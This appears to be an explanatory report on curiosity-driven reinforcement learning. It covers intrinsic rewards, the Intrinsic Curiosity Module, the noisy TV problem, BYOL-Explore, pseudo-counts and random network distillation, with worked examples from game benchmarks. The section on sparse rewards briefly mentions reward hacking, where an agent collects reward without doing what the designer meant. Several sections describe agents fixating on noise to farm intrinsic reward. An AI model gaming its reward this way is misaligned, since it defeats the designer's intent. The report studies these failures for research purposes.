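# Curiosity-driven AI: how machines explore and learn without an assigned task

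## What it means for a machine to explore without being told what to do

Curiosity-driven AI is the part of machine learning that gives systems a reason to explore other than an assigned task. Most learning systems get better at something a person has specified, such as winning a game or labelling a picture. A curiosity-driven system is guided, partly or entirely, by something it measures in its own experience, such as how often its predictions are wrong or how rarely it has been in its current situation. Researchers use this approach mainly because some tasks give so little feedback that a system must explore well before it can learn them, and because skills learned without a task may help with many later ones. Most of the work builds on reinforcement learning.

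### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The learner, called the agent, might be a program that plays a video game or controls a robot. At each time step it receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and produces an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers.

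After each action the agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. An extrinsic reward comes from the environment or the designer and measures success at a task: 1 for a won game, say, and 0 for everything else. The agent learns to increase its return, meaning the total reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as

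$$\mathcal{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $R$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything that might happen under that policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Because the sum includes future rewards, a good policy may give up reward now to collect more later.

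Some agents also contain a world model, which learns to predict what the agent will observe after an action. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes it as a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of input and action. An agent can use this model to plan, and it can use the model's prediction errors as a guide to where there is more to learn. Several kinds of artificial curiosity build on this second use.

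### Why random trial fails when rewards are sparse

An agent that has not yet earned any reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it usually starts by acting at random. This works if rewards come often, but in many problems they don't. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero adds nothing to the return, and that non-zero rewards may arrive only after a long sequence of actions. A sparse reward is an extrinsic reward that stays at zero until the whole sequence succeeds.

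Suppose a lock takes a sequence of 20 left-or-right choices and opens only if all 20 are correct. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the lock opens and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses at random opens it with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, which is once in 1,048,576 attempts on average, or about 21 million individual choices. Each extra choice in the sequence doubles the number of attempts needed, so a lock with 30 choices takes about a billion.

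The agent also learns nothing during the long wait. An attempt with 19 correct choices gets the same reward, zero, as an attempt with none. This gives the learning algorithm no basis for changing the policy, so the millionth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. Suppose instead that the lock gave a small reward after each correct choice. Since each position has only two options, one mistake at a position would reveal the right answer, and the agent would know the whole combination after at most 20 mistakes.

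A designer can add such intermediate rewards by hand, but must know the solution, or at least what progress towards it looks like. Yu and colleagues warn that this can also lead to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to collect the reward without doing what the designer meant. Outside games and laboratories, there may be no convenient score. *Curiosity May Be Vital for Truly Smart AI* (Knight, 2017) quotes Pulkit Agrawal, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, as saying that "rewards in the real world are very sparse."

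Curiosity is another solution, in which the agent generates its own intermediate feedback. Suppose each correct choice lifts a visible pin in the lock, up to the first mistake. Half of all random attempts lift at least one pin, and one in 32 lifts five or more. An agent rewarded for reaching pin positions it has rarely seen can therefore start learning within a few dozen attempts and build on the choices that got it that far.

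This works only if the lock responds visibly to what the agent enters. If it looks the same whatever the agent tries, a reward for novelty can at best steer the agent away from combinations it has already tried, which only cuts the average search from about a million attempts to about half a million.

### Rewards the agent computes for itself

An intrinsic reward is a number that the agent computes from its own experience, such as surprise or novelty, and learns to increase. A curiosity objective is the rule that defines an intrinsic reward meant to produce exploration. The usual way to combine it with a task is to add the two rewards at every step:

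$$r_t = r_t^{\text{ext}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

The designer sets the weight $\beta$. A larger value makes the agent explore more, possibly at the expense of the task. Yu and colleagues write the mixture as $\lambda r^{\text{int}} + (1-\lambda) r^{\text{ext}}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When $\lambda < 1$, this is the same formula up to an overall scale, with $\beta = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. When $\lambda = 1$, the extrinsic term disappears and the agent learns from its curiosity objective alone.

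The learning algorithm does not have to change when the reward comes from curiosity instead of an assigned task. At each step, Schmidhuber's 1991 system added a curiosity term to the external reward, "if there is any". Barto points out more generally that reinforcement learning takes the reward as given, whatever its source.

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan define an intrinsic reward as one that compares pieces of information without regard to what they mean. They reject the simpler definition, that the reward arises inside the agent, because a child who does homework to get a dream job years later has an internal motive, yet the homework is only a means to something else. A robot that seeks surprising readings from any sensor meets their criterion. A robot that seeks a full battery does not, even though the battery is inside it, because the reward depends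 on that particular reading representing energy.

Barto doubts that there is a clean line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. He places rewards on a continuum according to how directly they serve evolutionary success, with eating near one end and play near the other. That may well be right about animals, but Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion is easier to apply to machines, since we can check whether a reward formula refers to the meaning of a sensor. Their criterion covers more than curiosity, though. As they acknowledge, a reward for the most *predictable* situations also counts as intrinsic, and an agent with that reward would typically not explore.

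### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary for this kind of exploration comes from psychology. In the 1940s Clark Hull explained behaviour through drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, anything that reduced a drive acted as a reward. Barto recounts that Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles and learned to solve them without being given food or water, which Hull's drives did not explain. Harlow and his colleagues proposed an additional drive to manipulate things. In 1959 Robert White objected that such additions made the concept of a drive unrecognisable, because exploration meets no bodily need and has no clear point of satisfaction. He instead proposed a general need to deal with the environment, which he called effectance motivation, and used the word competence for effective interaction with it.

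Daniel Berlyne asked which qualities of a thing make an animal or a person explore it. His answer included novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. All of these depend on comparing information, such as what one sees now with what one has seen before or expected to see. A program can make such comparisons too, which made his list unusually useful to computer scientists. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) describes Berlyne's hypothesis about the level of stimulation as an inverted U. In this account, too little stimulation is boring, too much is uncomfortable, and the attraction is greatest in between.

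Programs with something like curiosity go back at least to Douglas Lenat's AM of 1976, which used hand-written rules about "interestingness" to direct its search. Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the idea into reinforcement learning in 1990 and 1991. His first version rewarded a controller whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. As the model improved, the reward for familiar situations fell and the controller moved on, which he called boredom. He then realized that if part of the environment is random, the model will keep making errors there and the controller will keep collecting reward, although there is nothing to learn. His 1991 paper therefore rewarded changes in the reliability of the model's predictions instead of the errors themselves.

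Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts and Satinder Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez at the University of Michigan gave the idea a different purpose in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (2004). They complained that researchers in effect built a new motivational system by hand for each new problem. They wanted an agent to learn reusable skills outside any particular problem and use them when a problem came along. Each skill resembles a subroutine, with a set of situations in which it can start, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping.

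Barto and Schmidhuber disagree about what curiosity is for. Barto reads Schmidhuber as saying that its sole purpose is to build a world model that predicts well. Barto himself thinks prediction is useful only because it helps with control. For example, people can't change the weather, but they use the forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella. He concedes that Schmidhuber would say the reverse, and leaves the question open.

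By the mid-2000s there were many such systems but no common scheme for comparing them. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that the psychological theories were too imprecise to implement and sometimes contradicted one another, and they offered a formal typology of computational approaches. Their follow-up paper on definitions sets out three classes of reward. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent expects with what it observes. Competence-based rewards compare the goals an agent sets itself with what it achieves. Morphological rewards depend only on how the signals at one moment relate to each other, such as whether several sensors change together, and not on what the agent has learned.

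### Three meanings of "without external prompts"

People describe quite different systems as exploring on their own, and the descriptions can mean at least three things.

An agent has **no task reward** when the extrinsic term in the formula is missing and nothing scores its success at a task. The agent may still have a goal. If someone asks a language model to build a tower and never scores the result, the model has an assigned goal but no task reward.

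An agent has **no assigned goal** when nobody has specified an outcome for it to bring about. It may still pursue self-set goals, which it generates or selects itself, and a designer may give it an intrinsic reward for reaching them.

In the strictest sense, exploring without being told what to do means that nobody has given the agent any directions about how to behave. A network that plays video games from pixels meets this condition trivially, because it cannot read. The condition is much harder for a language model to meet, because it works by continuing text that someone has to supply. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left language-model agents on a simulated island with no task or reward, but the agents still had a system prompt, a persona file that described them as "naturally curious" and easily bored, and an automatic prompt to continue whenever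 they stopped. Such a system can fairly be called a "task-free agent" if the term means only that nobody assigned it a task.

Even an agent that meets all three conditions works within choices that people made. They wrote its curiosity objective, built its environment and decided what it can sense and do there. Barto and colleagues' simulated playroom shows how much these choices can settle in advance. The playroom contained a light switch, a ball, a bell, two coloured blocks and a toy monkey. The researchers decided that changes in light and sound would count as salient. The agent earned intrinsic reward only from salient events that it had failed to predict, so it earned none from an event that changed neither light nor sound, however unusual the event was.

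The researchers also graded the objects by difficulty. The monkey cries out only when the room is dark, the music is on and the bell rings. An agent with no learned skills needs 14 steps to make this happen, while one that can already work the light, the music and the bell needs far fewer decisions. The agent had to discover the sequence for itself, but the researchers had built it into the room. A language-model agent's persona is another such design choice, and a rather direct one if it tells the agent to be curious.

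### Four families of curiosity objective

Designers therefore specify a measure of what is worth exploring, and most measures in use belong to one of four families. The lock with visible pins shows how they differ.

- **Prediction error:** the agent earns a reward when an observation departs from what its world model predicted, as when a pin rises unexpectedly.
- **Novelty:** the agent earns a reward for reaching states it has seldom or never visited, such as the first time ten pins are up at once.
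- **Learning:** the agent earns a reward when its errors fall or its beliefs about how the world works change, so the pins pay only while it is getting better at predicting them.
- **Control:** the agent earns a reward for having influence over what it will observe later, or for getting better at reaching goals it has set itself, such as raising exactly seven pins.

These families do not match Oudeyer and Kaplan's classes exactly. Their knowledge-based class includes the first three families and empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations. Empowerment falls in that class because an agent calculates it from probabilities of what it will observe. This report instead groups empowerment with control, alongside the self-set goals of their competence-based class, because both reward an agent for what it can bring about.

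## Rewarding errors in prediction

Schmidhuber was the first to reward an agent for its world model's mistakes. This is easy in a small simulated world but harder when the agent observes camera images with thousands of pixels, many of which change for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error in predicting the pixels stays high. An agent rewarded for that error will keep watching the leaves, even though their movement doesn't matter.

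The Berkeley team built the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) to avoid this problem, and researchers still use it as a standard comparison for new curiosity objectives.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues divide the causes of change in an agent's observations into three kinds: things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things that do neither (such as the leaves). They wanted prediction errors to reflect the first two and ignore the third, without anyone labelling which is which. Three neural networks do the work:

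1. The **encoder** turns an observation $s_t$ into a shorter list of numbers $\phi(s_t)$, called features. In the experiments an observation was four consecutive greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels, and the encoder reduced it to 288 features.
2. The **inverse model** receives the features from before and after an action, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$, and guesses which action $a_t$ came between them.
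3. The **forward model** receives $\phi(s_t)$ and the action, and predicts the next features. Its prediction is $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.

The inverse model's loss is small when it gives the true action a high probability $p$. The forward model's loss is half the squared distance between predicted and actual features:

$$L_I = -\log p\big(a_t \mid \phi(s_t), \phi(s_{t+1})\big), \qquad L_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

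The intrinsic reward is the forward loss multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

The same error therefore trains two parts of the system in opposite directions. The forward model learns to reduce it, while the policy learns to find situations in which it is large. All the parts learn together by minimising

$$-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] + (1-\beta)L_I + \beta L_F$$

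where $r_t$ includes any extrinsic reward. The team set $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so the inverse loss counted four times as much as the forward loss.

The filtering comes from the inverse model. If the agent steps left, the walls shift across the image, and the shift shows which action it took. The leaves move the same way whichever action the agent takes, so their positions don't help the inverse model, and training doesn't push the encoder to record them. The inverse loss also keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same features. With the forward loss alone, the encoder could do that, which would make every prediction perfect and every reward zero.

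This argument works better for the leaves than for the other driver's car. The car can hit the agent, but its movements don't show what the agent just did, so the encoder may drop them too. The team wanted the features to include anything that can affect the agent, but the inverse loss doesn't directly train the encoder to keep that information.

Suppose the encoder produces only three features and $\eta = 1$. The agent walks through a door for the first time. The forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), and the actual features are (0.6, 0.2, 0.1). The differences are 0.4, −0.3 and 0, their squares add up to 0.25, and the reward is 0.125. After a few more visits the model predicts (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). The squared error is now 0.01 and the reward is 0.005, which is 25 times smaller than before, so the agent can get more reward elsewhere.

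Now suppose the agent predicts pixels instead, and random noise fills 40% of a 42 × 42 image, or about 706 pixels. If each noise pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, the best guess is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The same formula gives a reward of about 88 at every step, and learning cannot reduce it.

### VizDoom and Super Mario Bros.

The team first tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The map had nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise, and an episode ended after 2,100 steps if it had not found one. In each of the two harder versions, the agent always started in the same room, which was 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route in one version and 350 in the other.

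At 270 steps, A3C, a common learning algorithm of the time, scored 0% without curiosity and 100% with ICM. A version that predicted pixels did about as well as ICM. At 350 steps, plain A3C and the pixel version each failed in all three runs, while ICM achieved a perfect score in two of three.

The team ran two further tests to see why ICM worked. When they replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the 270-step version, ICM still achieved a perfect score while the pixel version did poorly, so the choice of features mattered when the image was noisy. When they replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, which showed that the reward had to depend on the agent's predictions.

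The team then removed the extrinsic reward altogether. In VizDoom, the agent learned to follow corridors and often reached the farthest rooms, over 250 steps away, while an agent acting at random tended to get stuck against walls. In Super Mario Bros., it crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to kill and dodge enemies without being rewarded for either, probably because dying early kept it in a part of the level that it could already predict.

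A pit 38% of the way through the level stopped the agent. Jumping it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that falls in gets no sign that there is anything on the other side. As with the lock that looks the same whatever the agent enters, there is no partial progress for curiosity to reward.

The agent's training on the first level carried over unevenly to later ones. Without further training, the policy covered an average distance of 319 on Level 3 but only 32 on Level 2, which looks different because it is set at night. Another 1.5 million training iterations on Level 2, with curiosity as the only reward, raised the distance there to 466, compared with 400 for an agent trained from scratch for the same number of iterations. On Level 3, however, further training reduced the distance from 319 to 98. Pathak and colleagues think the agent reached an obstacle it could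 not pass and had nothing left to learn in the area leading up to it, so it received almost no reward. Its policy then degenerated, which they compare to boredom.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They kept ICM's forward model but compared four kinds of features: raw pixels, ICM's inverse-model features, features from a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, and random features, which came from a network left at its random starting weights.

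Random features have the advantage of staying the same during training. Learned features change, so the reward for the same event changes even if the forward model has learned nothing new about it.

The researchers used game scores only to evaluate the agents. Curiosity with features learned by an inverse model scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and curiosity with random features did so in 70%. Pixel prediction did badly everywhere. The learned features beat the random ones in only 55% of the games, but they generalized better in Super Mario Bros., where skills learned with random features did not transfer to a level with a different colour scheme.

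Random play is easy to beat, but in a few games, such as Atlantis, the curious agents did worse. The results were more impressive in Super Mario Bros., where the agent discovered 11 levels with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, a more stable learning algorithm and much longer training. An agent rewarded for prediction error can therefore get past the pit that stopped the 2017 agent.

Burda and colleagues first had to rule out a trivial explanation for why rewarding surprise would raise game scores. Most learning algorithms receive a signal when an episode ends, and this signal can contain a lot of information about the task. For example, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will score well in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The researchers therefore removed the signal, so that the agent experienced death as just another change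 of scene.

The agents still avoided dying. Death sends the player back to the start of the game, which the forward model already predicts well, so dying earns little reward. In Breakout, breaking a brick scores points and also leaves a more complicated pattern. The researchers suggest that game designers use new sights to guide players through a game, so seeking novelty often leads to progress. If so, the agents' scores depend partly on how the games were designed, and we should expect curiosity to work less well in places that nobody designed to be explored.

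In two-player Pong, both paddles learned from curiosity, and neither side received any reward for winning. The rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) described two bots that had given up the match to see how long they could keep the ball going, which wrongly implies that they had been trying to win.

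### The noisy TV problem

Schmidhuber's worry about random environments can be put in numbers. If the reward is the surprise $-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, its average under a perfect model is the entropy of the next state:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big] = H(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

An agent's surprise is zero in a corridor that always looks the same, but 10 bits each time a television jumps at random to one of 1,024 channels, however long the agent watches. An agent that maximises surprise will eventually get more reward in front of the television than anywhere else, which is known as the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can occur without true randomness if the model is too weak or the agent sees too little of its surroundings.

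ICM succeeded with white noise that appeared whatever the agent did, but it can fail when the agent can trigger unpredictable changes. Suppose the agent has a remote control for a television. The channel changes only when the agent presses the button, so a change of channel reveals the action. The encoder processes each observation separately, so the inverse model can detect the change only if the features record what is on the screen. The forward model must then predict those features, but it cannot predict the next channel.

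Burda and colleagues placed agents in a 3-D maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-model features, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training.

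The agents in that maze had an extrinsic reward to draw them away from the television. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested agents without such a reward on a 30 × 30 grid in which each cell displayed 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid every cell had a fixed pattern, and in the other half the pattern was random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the world model's error on the fixed half only. An agent that wandered at random ended with an error of 2.35. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended with 7.11, about the error of a model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel. It had moved into the random half within a few thousand steps and had learned essentially nothing about the fixed patterns.

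Some researchers reward something other than prediction error, such as disagreement among several models or the agent's learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a reward for learning progress, still describes robust exploration around noise as an open problem. Other researchers keep prediction error as the reward but change what the model predicts, what information it has, or how much error counts as normal.

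### Better features do not remove the noise

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, changed the target. Their world model at DeepMind predicts features that come from a slowly updated copy of its own encoder. After each training step, the copy keeps 99% of its old weights and takes 1% from the current encoder. The target therefore improves with training but changes slowly enough to learn from. The reward for one prediction compares the predicted features $\hat z$ with the target $z$, after scaling both to length one:

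$$\left\|\frac{\hat z}{\|\hat z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|}\right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(\hat z, z)$$

The prediction error is 0 when the predicted and actual vectors point in the same direction, 2 when they are at right angles and 4 when they are opposite. The model predicts several steps ahead, and the reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors in all the earlier predictions of it.

The researchers tested BYOL-Explore on eight 3-D tasks that require a precise sequence of interactions with objects. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make progress on these tasks. Using its curiosity reward together with the extrinsic one, BYOL-Explore performed strongly on five of them, while ICM scored nothing on most. A larger variant beat human scores on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. With no extrinsic reward, the agent visited more than 20 rooms on average in Montezuma's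 Revenge, where the player must collect keys and avoid traps.

Fixed random targets did much worse than learned ones on the 3-D tasks and the hard Atari games. This qualifies the 2018 finding that random features are nearly as good as learned ones. Random features seem to be enough for an agent to move around, but not to work out what objects do.

BYOL-Explore still rewards raw error, and Guo and colleagues limit their claim to environments with fairly deterministic dynamics. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) show why in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, where they put the agent in a small maze. Doing nothing covered its view with random pixels, and BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly.

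Their fix gives the model extra information after the outcome. Suppose you bet that a die will show a six, and you lose. You could not have predicted the loss, but you can now infer that the die showed another number, which explains the loss under the rules. Someone who doesn't know the rules could not make this inference. So the size of the error *in hindsight* measures what the agent doesn't understand, without counting what nobody could have known.

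In the algorithm, one network looks at the whole transition from state $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ and produces a hindsight variable $z$. A second network $f$ reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and $z$. The reward is the average of

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\big\|x_{t+1} - f(x_t, a_t, z)\big\|^2 + \log\frac{p(z \mid x_t, a_t)}{p(z)}$$

Without the second term, $z$ could copy the outcome, which would make every reconstruction perfect and remove all curiosity. This term is zero on average only when $z$ is independent of the state and the action. The networks therefore learn to put the dice roll into $z$ but leave out anything the agent could have predicted.

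With this change the agent explored the maze as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress without extrinsic reward, while the hindsight version explored most of the rooms. The hindsight version did no worse than BYOL-Explore when the game was deterministic. It also improved the score in most of the ten hard Atari games with sticky actions, but the researchers ran each of those only once. These results are encouraging, but they show that the repair works well against noise added to a game, which is still some way from the unpredictability a camera would record in a busy street.

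Bhaskara and Wang use a simpler correction. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the error that remains on each transition after the world model has trained on it, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that estimate. On their grid, the only environment where they have tested it, this reduced the final error to 1.86, compared with 1.74 for a version given the true amount of noise.

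A similar correction helps with simulated robot arms. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) reward an arm for collecting images that help a vision model learn. Their baseline rewards images that the vision model reconstructs badly. When they added the world model's raw prediction error to the reward, the final reconstruction error fell by 6.8%, but the arm also made large, jerky movements because these are hard to predict. When they instead rewarded only prediction errors above the level expected for that situation, the movements became smoother and the reduction grew to 14.5%.

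### Contrastive curiosity

ICM's scores from 2017 are now mostly of historical interest, but the method still appears in new comparisons. For example, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller et al., 2026) includes it among 20 objectives for training a simulated fruit fly. Another of the 20 is C-TeC, a newer descendant of ICM that makes a different kind of prediction about what the agent will see.

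Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, do not train C-TeC to predict the next observation. One encoder, $\phi$, represents the current state and action, and another, $\psi$, represents a state that came some time later. During training the encoders see one future state that really followed and many that did not. They learn to place the true pair close together and the false pairs far apart. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the current pair and the future state $s_f$ that the agent actually reached:

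$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \big\|\phi(s_t, a_t) - \psi(s_f)\big\|$$

The reward is high when the encoders would not have matched the future state to the starting point. If the encoders were perfect, the average reward would be the entropy of the future states plus a term that favours states the agent has visited before. The agent would therefore seek situations that could lead to many different places it knows how to reach.

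The encoders can ignore noise for much the same reason as in ICM. Pixels redrawn at random at every step do not help identify which future followed. In principle, training the encoders to identify the future also handles the other driver's car better than ICM does, since a collision changes the future whether or not the agent caused it.

Without any extrinsic reward, C-TeC reached more distinct positions than ICM in simulated mazes and a task with a robot arm. A humanoid trained with C-TeC learned to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, a behavior that none of the other methods produced. Results were more mixed against ETD, a 2025 method that rewards distance in time from earlier states. The two performed about equally in a maze for a four-legged robot. C-TeC did better with the humanoid and much better in the survival game Crafter, but ETD was better at moving a cube with the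 arm.

Mohamed and colleagues also tested C-TeC on a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region, and it visited every cell. However, the robots in their other experiments received joint angles and positions instead of images, and the team leaves learning from pixels to future work. So we don't yet know whether C-TeC would ignore a television seen through a camera.

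## Rewarding what has rarely been seen

A novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward that shrinks as the agent visits a state, or states like it, more often. It doesn't require a world model, because the agent only has to keep track of where it has been. In a small world it can keep a table of the number of visits to each state, $N(s)$, and compute

$$r^{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after 4 and 0.1 after 100. It uses a square root because the typical error of an estimate from $N$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the bonus is large where the agent's estimates could still be badly wrong. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) noted that count bonuses came with mathematical guarantees but had played no part in the recent successes of reinforcement learning.

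Counting visits in a table only helps when states repeat. In a video game, an enemy one pixel further to the left makes a new image and therefore a new row. Almost every row then has a count of 1 and almost every image earns the full bonus, so the agent gets no guidance. To use novelty in such a game, an agent needs a way to decide when two images are similar enough to share a count.

For years researchers compared their solutions on one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and rewards can be hundreds of actions apart. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The average human score is 4,753. Researchers measure training in frames. The game shows 60 frames a second,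 so a billion frames is a little over six months of continuous play.

### Counting images that never repeat

Bellemare's team at DeepMind replaced the table with a density model, which estimates how probable an image is, given all the images so far. The model shrinks each image to 42 × 42 grey pixels and predicts each pixel from some of the pixels before it. It can assign a fairly high probability to an image that resembles earlier ones, even if the agent has never seen that exact image.

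The team turned this probability into a count by measuring how much it rises when the model sees the image once more. Call the probability $\rho$ before the update and $\rho'$ after it. If the model were a simple tally, with $\hat N$ visits to this image among $\hat n$ observations, then

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

The model supplies $\rho$ and $\rho'$, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The first gives $\hat n = \hat N/\rho$. Substituting this into the second gives $\rho'(\hat N/\rho + 1) = \hat N + 1$, and solving for $\hat N$ gives the pseudo-count:

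$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

We can check the formula against an actual count. If the agent has seen an image once in ten observations, $\rho = 1/10$. One more sighting makes it two in eleven, so $\rho' = 2/11$. The top and bottom of the fraction are then both 9/110, so the pseudo-count is 1, which matches the one time the agent had seen the image before.

Now suppose the agent sees an image for the first time. The model gives it a probability of 0.02 because it looks like earlier images, and 0.03 after the update. The pseudo-count is 1.94, so the agent treats the image as if it had seen it about twice.

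Bellemare and colleagues tested this in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They made the chicken wait for 250,000 frames, walk for 250,000, and then do both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. But it was only a fraction of the true count. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited, because waiting looks partly like reaching the far side.

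Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points in Montezuma's Revenge. With the pseudo-count bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 rooms consistently within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, which is little training by later standards, but Burda and colleagues list the average score as 3,700.

*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains that the formula needs a density model that learns more slowly over time and never gives an image a lower probability after training on it. A neural network does not automatically meet either requirement, though a tally meets both. For example, the thousandth observation changes a tally's proportions much less than the tenth.

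An agent can do without a density model by compressing each image into a short code and counting the codes in a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Tang and colleagues did this in 2017 with both simple and learned codes. If the codes keep too much detail, they will rarely repeat, and if they keep too little, the agent cannot tell a new room from an old one.

### A random network as a novelty detector

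*Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises pseudo-counts for their complicated computation and for estimates that can vary widely. Random network distillation (RND), the method that Burda and colleagues introduced, is much simpler. It uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers. The novelty bonus is its error:

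$$r^{\text{int}} = \big\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\big\|^2$$

The numbers have no meaning. The method works because a trained network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. The researchers checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and tested it on new images of the other digit. The error was smaller when the training data contained more examples of that digit.

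In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible image, which would remove the bonus even for places the agent has never been. This did not happen with the digits, but it is a real concern over a long training run. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two serious drawbacks of RND: the bonus gradually disappears, and the random network needs careful initialisation.

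RND resists one kind of noise that keeps a world model's error high. If a coin flip decides which of two familiar rooms the agent enters, a world model cannot predict which room it will be. RND's predictor only has to process the room the agent sees, and its error is low because it has already trained on both.

Something very similar happened in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions. Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for its errors in predicting the next observation, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, because the game might repeat its previous action. It averaged 400 points, while an RND agent averaged 8,152.

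RND's reward for watching a television with 1,024 fixed channels should also fade once the agent has seen each channel often enough, so RND avoids this version of the noisy TV problem. Static is harder because every frame is a new image. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) tested a similar case in a maze where every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step. The RND agent learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the episode. It had little reason to explore further, since stepping back and forth between two positions already produced a stream of new images.

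RND took about 2 billion frames to reach its score of 8,152, with no human demonstrations and no access to the game's internal state. With eight times as much training, its average score rose to 10,070. Even without extrinsic reward, one run found 21 of the 24 rooms.

Late in training, once the agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. For example, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, although this did not help it get further in the game. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments remained novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

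The agent also rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key can open any door but works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent must therefore leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would bring an immediate reward. Saving a key produces nothing new at the time, so the bonus does little to encourage it. The researchers concluded that RND can handle the consequences of short-term decisions but not plans this long.

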